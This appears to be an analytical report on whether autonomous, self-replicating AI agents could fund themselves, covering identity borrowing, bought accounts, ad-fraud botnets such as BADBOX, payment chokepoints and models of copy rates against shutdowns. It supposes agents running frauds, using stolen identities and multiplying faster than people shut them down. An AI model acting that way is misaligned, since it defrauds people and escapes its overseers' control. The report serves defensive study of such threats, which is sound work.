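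Frozen addresses held an average of about $293,000 in USDC or $453,000 in USDT. An agent with a few hundred dollars is therefore an unlikely target, since a court order would cost more than its balance. An agent with a large balance would be at greater risk. It could protect itself by holding other cryptocurrencies, but their prices would change, and it would have to convert them whenever a seller wanted USDC.

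### Getting an identity through other people

Cryptocurrency doesn't change how an advertising company pays. If the company requires a verified bank account, an agent has to find one, most likely through a person. US court cases show that some people will lend their names and homes to workers they have never met.

North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at US companies by posing as Americans, with help from people in the United States. One of them, Christina Chapman, kept employers' laptops in her Arizona home so that the workers seemed to be in the country. The US Department of Justice says the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. That is about $55,000 per company, enough to pay a modest agent's computing bill for six years. In 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

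In another case, three American men pleaded guilty in November 2025 to providing identities for overseas workers. According to the Department of Justice, employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries. The three men received at least $51,397, $4,500 and $3,450, which together is less than 5% of the salaries. If a helper charged an agent 5% of its income, the agent would have to earn about $25.30 a day instead of $24.

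AI agents could replace the overseas workers in these schemes more easily than they could replace the helpers. The workers wrote software, which agents do well. The helpers supplied a legal identity and a home address, and two of the three men took drug tests for the workers. The comparison is limited, though, because a government with years of experience supported the workers, while an agent would have to find willing helpers and keep them honest by itself.

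Simple accounts cost very little. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to get a new account past a text-message check. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and require photo identification. But only 21% of the researchers' own attempts to verify Facebook accounts through one large seller succeeded.

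A 26-cent text-message check is hardly an obstacle to an agent that earns $24 a day. But the index covers only phone verification, not accounts that can receive advertising money. Those accounts should cost much more, because the seller gives up a real person's documents and risks being held responsible for what the buyer does. The price in Japan is 19 times the American price, which suggests that identity rules can raise costs considerably even when they don't stop the trade.

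An agent could also hire a helper openly through a platform such as RentaHuman. Qu and colleagues expect that agents could become employers on a large scale. They worry that people would end up working to help a machine survive and grow, and that an agent could hire people to help with crimes such as selling drugs. A person hired for one small task may see nothing suspicious in it and not know what the rest of the operation does.

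### Is it realistic to say that nobody is behind the agent?

Being paid without a person behind it is realistic for a narrow kind of agent, one that sells small services for cryptocurrency and pays for its model use the same way. A person would have launched it and probably given it some starting money, but could then leave. Existing payment systems allow this, though no published record shows such an agent covering its costs for long. Truth Terminal had its creator behind it, and Automaton's agents depend on a company for their servers.

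Investment fraud is the main exception to the shortage of customers, because its victims already pay mostly in cryptocurrency. But agents that ran such frauds would also be the most likely to have their stablecoins frozen.

An agent that earns money from advertising, royalties or ordinary freelance work is much more likely to rely on a person. That person could be a partner who takes a share, someone paid once to open an account, or someone whose identity the agent has stolen. The agent might then make every business decision and still depend on somebody else's name.

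### Who is responsible?

Under existing law, a person who knowingly collected an agent's fraudulent income would risk prison, whether or not they controlled the agent. Chapman didn't do the North Korean workers' jobs, but went to prison for making the fraud possible.

Fraud charges generally require intent, so they generally wouldn't apply to someone who helped unknowingly. Police and tax authorities would probably still contact that person first, because the account is in their name. A victim of identity theft might have to prove that they never received the money.

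Developers can be liable too. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, in which a judge ruled in 2025 that a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers could go ahead. Such a claim is harder to bring against the developer of a self-funding agent that has copied itself and rewritten its strategies many times, because the agent's behaviour may no longer resemble anything the developer designed. The developer may also be anonymous.

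Payment records might not identify anyone either. Hodge notes that most people who run agents don't declare themselves in the public registers, and that nobody verifies the declarations of those who do. The payments are also too small to trigger most checks based on value.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, similar to a company's, so that a court could fine an agent or order it to stop. The agent would have to carry insurance or put up a bond, which is money set aside for anyone it harms. They warn that full legal status could let people escape blame for the harm an agent does, so they would also hold liable anyone who played a material part in launching it or benefited from it.

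Fines would not work well on an agent that barely breaks even, because it spends nearly everything it earns on computing. If it cheated 1,000 customers of $5 each, a court might find only $100 in its wallet to cover $5,000 in claims. A bond would leave more money to repay the customers, but an agent hiding from the law would have no reason to provide one. The companies that sell it computing could demand the bond in advance, although they would need to know which of their customers were agents with nobody behind them.

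## How well can these schemes be detected and shut down?

Security firms often detect automated money-making schemes, and platforms often close the accounts behind them, but many schemes come back. BADBOX, a family of botnets that runs mostly on cheap TV boxes, has returned twice since researchers found it in 2023. Cutting off payments has worked better against some kinds of online crime, because a seller can replace a website in minutes but may need weeks to find a new bank.

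Detecting a scheme or closing one of its accounts doesn't necessarily make the whole channel unprofitable. An ad company might notice that one site's visitors are fake but miss the operator's ten similar sites. Even if it closed all eleven accounts, the operator might open eleven more. The channel becomes unprofitable when a new account costs more than it is likely to earn. Until then, a self-funding agent could keep funding itself despite losing many accounts.

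### How much fake traffic gets past the filters?

Ad companies can catch the simplest bots by checking visits against a list, because many bots identify themselves and the internet addresses of large data centres are well known. Bots that pose as people take more work to find, since analysts have to look for unusual patterns across many visits.

Even a simple check for whether a visitor is a bot often fails. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* examined visits by three sets of harmless bots, which crawl the web for purposes such as academic research and cybersecurity. A tool from Integral Ad Science, which sells fraud detection, classed as human 17% of the visits by bots that declared themselves and 77% of the visits by bots that didn't.

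Some advertisers paid millions of dollars a year to avoid bots, yet were still billed for ads shown to bots that openly identified themselves as bots. In some cases the bot-detection tool correctly identified a bot and the page showed it ads anyway, so better detection alone would not have helped.

These results suggest that an agent's fake visitors wouldn't have to look exactly like real ones to get past some paid filters. But the 77% doesn't measure how much ad fraud succeeds. These bots weren't used to make money, and fraudulent traffic may be easier to spot because it has to keep visiting the sites that pay its operator. An ad company can also refuse to pay a site after a filter has let a visit through.

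### How BADBOX kept coming back

The first BADBOX devices came with a backdoor, hidden software that let the operators install whatever they liked. HUMAN Security counted about 74,000 of these devices. One program they installed, which HUMAN named PEACHPIT, sent 9 billion fake bid requests a day at its peak. It ran on 280,000 devices, so many of those must have been outside the 74,000.

HUMAN found a way to recognise and block PEACHPIT's requests, and the operators abandoned the program. This ended one source of income, but the backdoor was still on the boxes.

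In December 2024, Germany's federal cybersecurity office redirected infected devices' traffic away from some of the BADBOX botnet's control servers, which kept the operators from sending those devices instructions, according to CyberInsider. But Germany could not reach many infected devices. When Bitsight took over one of BADBOX's domains, more than 160,000 IP addresses connected to it within 24 hours, Security Affairs reports. Most of the infected devices were in Russia, China, India, Belarus, Brazil and Ukraine.

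By early 2025 the operators were running a larger version. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* describes more than a million infected devices in 222 countries and territories, which made money through 24 apps and 955 gaming websites. HUMAN, Google and other organisations partly disrupted the operation.

In July 2025, Google sued 25 unnamed people or organisations in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the number of infected devices at over 10 million. Better counting may explain some of the increase from one million. Google also set its Android security software to block BADBOX apps automatically. This probably helped people with ordinary phones more than owners of the infected boxes, which were uncertified and lacked Google's protections.

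The lawsuit was meant to help Google dismantle the operation behind the botnet. Krebs on Security (2026) later linked some of the botnet's web addresses to companies in Beijing, where a New York court has little power to enforce its orders.

BADBOX 3.0 became public in November 2026. HUMAN found that it had produced about 40 billion bid requests a day at its peak, more than 4% of the internet-connected TV traffic HUMAN observed (Zorz, 2026, *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*). The operators had reused parts of both earlier versions. A residential proxy network exposed during the 2.0 investigation was back under a new name, with a web address registered in March 2026. The operators also kept copies of their fraud software in several places, so the boxes could still download it after one copy was removed.

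| Version | Devices counted | Peak ad requests |
|---|---|---|
| BADBOX, 2023 | 74,000 with the backdoor; 280,000 running PEACHPIT | 9 billion a day |
| BADBOX 2.0, 2025 | Over 1 million, later over 10 million | 5 billion a week |
| BADBOX 3.0, 2026 | No published count | 40 billion a day |

The table doesn't show steady growth. BADBOX 2.0 had far more devices than the first version but sent less than a tenth as many ad requests. Some of the 40 billion requests in 2026 were for ads that no device ever played (ThreatRoundup, 2026), so requests can rise without any new devices.

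Requests are not income either, but a scheme this size could still make money despite very good filtering. If only one request in 10,000 led to a paid ad, at $2 per thousand ads, the operators would have received $8,000 on a peak day, enough to pay for a day's computing for 333 modest agents.

### Did the latest takedown go further?

The most recent action was aimed partly at a manufacturer. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a backdoor on more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concludes that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, installed it deliberately and sold access to gangs that ran ad fraud and proxy networks. Google cut ties with the company and used legal action to take down the web addresses that controlled the boxes, as Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports.

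Google and its partners also took down addresses belonging to Videostrong's customers. They expect this to cut the customers off from at least 10 million more devices. Some of these addresses controlled BADBOX 3.0, according to *BADBOX 3.0 Returns as the Biggest Ad Fraud Operation Ever Disclosed* (Faisal, 2026).

It is too early to tell whether this will last. HUMAN has linked BADBOX 3.0 to a different manufacturer, TXCZ, and expects the operators to adapt. Operators can replace the devices they lose as long as some factory will ship infected boxes and people keep buying them.

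Operators can also recover from a takedown by buying replacement capacity. Google took down much of a proxy network called IPIDEA in January 2026 and another called NetNut in July. After the January takedown, Google (2026) noticed that proxy companies that had lost devices started buying capacity from their competitors. Customers might hardly notice the difference, though a company presumably makes less money as a reseller.

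Takedowns may still be useful. BADBOX might have grown faster without them, and nobody outside the operation knows how much income it lost. Schemes that shut down for good also attract less attention than ones that return. The BADBOX operators survived partly because they had suppliers and probably savings, which an agent earning barely more than $24 a day would lack.

### Why payment is often the weakest point

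The best evidence on where to intervene comes from research on spam. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the business behind junk email from the first message to the delivered goods in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They gathered nearly a billion web links over three months, mostly from spam, then identified the sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They made more than 100 purchases to find out who handled the money.

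One order for tablets shows how spread out the business was. The website was on a machine in Brazil, the system that directed visitors to it was in China, and the payment page was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan received the money, and the tablets came from India.

The seller could have replaced the machine in Brazil easily, but replacing the bank would have been much harder. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. The researchers suggested that Western banks refuse certain card payments to those banks. According to Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*, a few test purchases would keep the list of banks up to date, and the researchers thought the list could change faster than sellers could find new banks.

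Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar, and *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the results. The researchers followed 40 sales programs, which ran the shops, took the payments and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers. Over two years, they made test purchases to see which banks each program used.

A brand owner generally made a complaint by buying something from a suspicious shop and reporting it to Visa or Mastercard, which identified the shop's bank. The bank could contest the complaint, but it faced rising fines if it did nothing (Krebs on Security, 2012). Banks typically closed the shop's account within a month of a complaint, according to Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*.

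Card sales of counterfeit software collapsed where a brand owner pursued these complaints persistently. The effect on online pharmacies was weaker. Some programs closed, others moved to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer visitors completed their orders.

Losing a bank account hurts a seller partly because the bank is holding some of the seller's money. McCoy and colleagues found that banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. Savage (2013) gives a profit of 16.3% for this kind of business. If a bank closed an account after 90 days and kept all the money it had held back, the seller's profit would fall from 16.3% of revenue to 6.3%. The seller would then spend weeks looking for another bank.

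vDOS was a criminal service that charged customers to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, it switched to Bitcoin, but this didn't solve the problem. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) analysed two years of the service's leaked records and found that customers who had paid through ordinary payment companies were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

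This is a bad sign for an agent that can accept only cryptocurrency. It has no bank account to lose, but many potential customers may never pay it. Cryptocurrency has become easier to use since 2016, though, so more customers might switch to it today.

Advertising has a similar bottleneck. Falé could sort Fengwo's 144 websites into seven groups by who received the money, so stopping payments to those groups would do more damage than blocking the sites one by one. But brand owners pushed the card companies to act, and banks faced fines if they didn't, whereas an advertiser often can't tell which site took its money, and the companies between the advertiser and the site earn a share of it.

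### What rules on mass-produced content did to earnings

Platforms can also ban or refuse to pay for a whole kind of content. Since March 2024, Google's search rules have banned producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI write them. YouTube doesn't pay ad revenue for mass-produced and repetitive videos, and it reworded this rule in July 2025 to clarify it.

Nobody seems to have published what content farms earned before and after these changes, so we can only make rough estimates. The 16 AI channels that YouTube closed had 4.7 billion views. At 5 cents to $2 per thousand, those views would have been worth between $235,000 and $9.4 million. The closures ended the channels' income, but the owners presumably kept what YouTube had already paid them.

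YouTube's decision in December to stop paying for AI-generated music could have a larger effect. Someone who loses one channel can start another, but YouTube won't pay for AI-generated music on the new channel either. The rule will work only if YouTube can tell which music is AI-generated, and it is too recent for there to be any evidence of how well it works.

Google's rule hasn't stopped people from starting content farms. NewsGuard's count of these sites more than doubled in the year to March 2026, although the average farm may earn less than before. The Pushpaganda stories also got into Google's Discover feed despite the rules.

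### How closures and payment delays affect profit

A simple model shows why it matters when a platform pays. Suppose an account costs $20 to open, earns $2 a day and has a 5% chance of closure each day. On average, it lasts 20 days and earns $40, for a profit of $20.

Suppose the platform holds each day's earnings for 30 days and keeps them if it closes the account. The operator gets paid for a day only if the account survives another 30 days. The chance of that is 0.95^30, about 21%, so the average account pays out about $8.60 and the operator loses $11.40 on it.

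If an account earns r a day, has a daily chance q of closure, and has to wait h days for its money, the average payout is

(r / q) × (1 − q)^h

| Daily chance of closure | Average life | Payout with no delay | Payout with a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 days | $200 | $148 |
| 2% | 50 days | $100 | $55 |
| 5% | 20 days | $40 | $8.60 |
| 10% | 10 days | $20 | $0.85 |

At a 5% chance of closure, a 14-day delay is enough to make the account lose money, but at 2%, the account still makes about $35 after a 30-day delay. A delay therefore works only if the platform is also fairly good at finding bad accounts. Michael Smith's music fraud lasted for years after the first complaints, which suggests the chance of closure can be very low.

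Whether an agent can cover $24 of daily computing depends on the delay. With no delay, each open account earns $2 a day and costs an average of $1 a day to replace, so 24 accounts cover the bill. With a 30-day delay, each account loses about 57 cents a day, so opening more accounts increases the loss.

Platforms often close accounts in groups. A platform that catches one account may look for others that behave the same way, and an agent's accounts could easily resemble each other. An agent with 24 accounts might lose all of them on the same day and need $480 to replace them.

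### Can copies appear faster than people remove them?

Qu and colleagues' condition for a lasting line of copies is that new ones start faster than people shut old ones down. If each agent starts an average of b copies a day and has a daily chance d of being shut down, the population grows when

b > d

Account costs affect the left side of this condition. An agent that runs 60 of the accounts described above and gets paid without delay makes $60 a day after replacing closed accounts. It spends $24 of that on computing and saves $36. A copy needs $1,200 for 60 new accounts and $168 for its first week of computing. The agent can therefore pay for one copy every 38 days, so b is about 2.6% a day.

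If hosting companies and model providers shut down more than 2.6% of the agents each day, the population will shrink even though every agent is profitable. If payments were delayed by 30 days, the agents would have no profits to spend on copies. They could still multiply if they stole computing power or used someone else's credit card, but then they would not be funding themselves.

Small populations can also die out by bad luck. If copying and shutdowns happen at random and independently, and the copying rate b is greater than the shutdown rate d, the chance that a single agent's line eventually dies out is d / b. With b at 2.6% and d at 2%, that is about 76%. The chance that the lines of ten agents all die out is about 6%.

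This supports the advice in *Personality Self-Replicators* to prepare early, because a small population is much easier to stop than a large one. The essay also cites Emotet, an ordinary malicious program, as a warning. Police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021 to stop it, but it was spreading again within a year.

### What would be different about an AI agent?

After a takedown, an agent could rebuild some parts of a scheme much faster than people can. It could write a new website in minutes and work through the night. But the slower parts of these schemes depended on other companies. BADBOX needed factories to ship infected boxes, and the spam sellers needed banks to approve them. Even if an agent filled in a bank's application form in seconds, it would still have to wait for the bank's decision.

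Police also can't arrest anyone if an agent runs a scheme with no person behind it. This would have mattered for vDOS, whose operators were caught, and for Smith, who went to prison. It would have made less difference to BADBOX, whose operators seem to be in China and have kept working despite a US lawsuit. Fear of arrest may also persuade some people to stop. ZeroAccess's operators paused click fraud for a few months after the police operation against them, whereas an agent might carry on until its money ran out.

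But an agent depends on companies that most botnets don't need, since botnets run simple programs on other people's devices and have no model provider. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists several ways to shut an agent down: its hosting company can switch off the server, its model provider can refuse its requests, and financial companies can cut off its money. Defenders could also exploit security flaws in the software that runs the agent.

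If a model provider refused to serve an agent, the loss would be especially damaging because the agent needs the model to plan its recovery. A click-fraud program can keep clicking after it loses contact with its operator, but an agent without a model can't write a web page, answer a customer or apply for a new account unless it has already arranged another provider.

An agent refused by one provider can go to another that will take its money, so providers would have to share information about the agents they refuse, much as Google shared information with other companies when it acted against NetNut. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze an agent's money, but they rarely do this for small balances.

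Finding a self-funding agent may be harder than cutting it off, because an agent that earns money honestly may give nobody a reason to look for it. These defences are therefore better suited to stopping fraudulent agents than self-funding agents in general.

### What stricter checks would cost honest users

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that hosting companies look for servers that make frequent calls to language models, but many honest businesses run servers like that. Suppose a million servers make such calls, and 1,000 of them run agents that no person controls. A test that catches 90% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other servers would flag 900 servers running agents and 9,990 honest ones. Switching off every flagged server would shut down about 11 honest servers for each agent.

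The company could ask flagged customers to prove who they are instead of cutting off their service. Most businesses could do this in a few minutes. It would be harder for people without the right documents and for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as activists under a repressive government.

Stricter payment rules have similar drawbacks. McCoy and colleagues report that a low-risk shop could accept cards for a fee of less than 2%, while a high-risk seller might be charged 10% or more. A legal online pharmacy could have to pay the higher rate because of what other pharmacies did. Blocking card payments also raises civil liberties concerns, as Discover Magazine notes, although banks already block some online gambling payments.

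Google warns that when criminals hijack a device and send traffic through its owner's home connection, internet companies may flag or block the owner's own traffic. The owner of an infected TV box, for example, could have trouble logging in to a bank without knowing why.

Rules on mass-produced content can also hurt honest creators. Constantin argues that YouTube's purge of AI channels is punishing people who make their own videos. These creators may lose years of work if YouTube removes their channels by mistake, while a content farm can rebuild a channel in an afternoon.

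A payment delay does less harm to honest account holders, because they eventually get their money. Under a 30-day delay, a hobbyist who earns $2 a day would have about $60 waiting at any time, which is a nuisance. A small business that earns $200 a day would have about $6,000 waiting while it still had to pay its staff. Platforms could limit the harm by delaying payments only for new accounts and shortening the wait as an account builds a good record.

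Honest users also need a way to appeal when a platform closes their account and keeps their money. But fraudsters appeal too, as Smith did, and an agent could write appeals for almost nothing, so platforms would need to judge appeals on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a customer who confirms a purchase.
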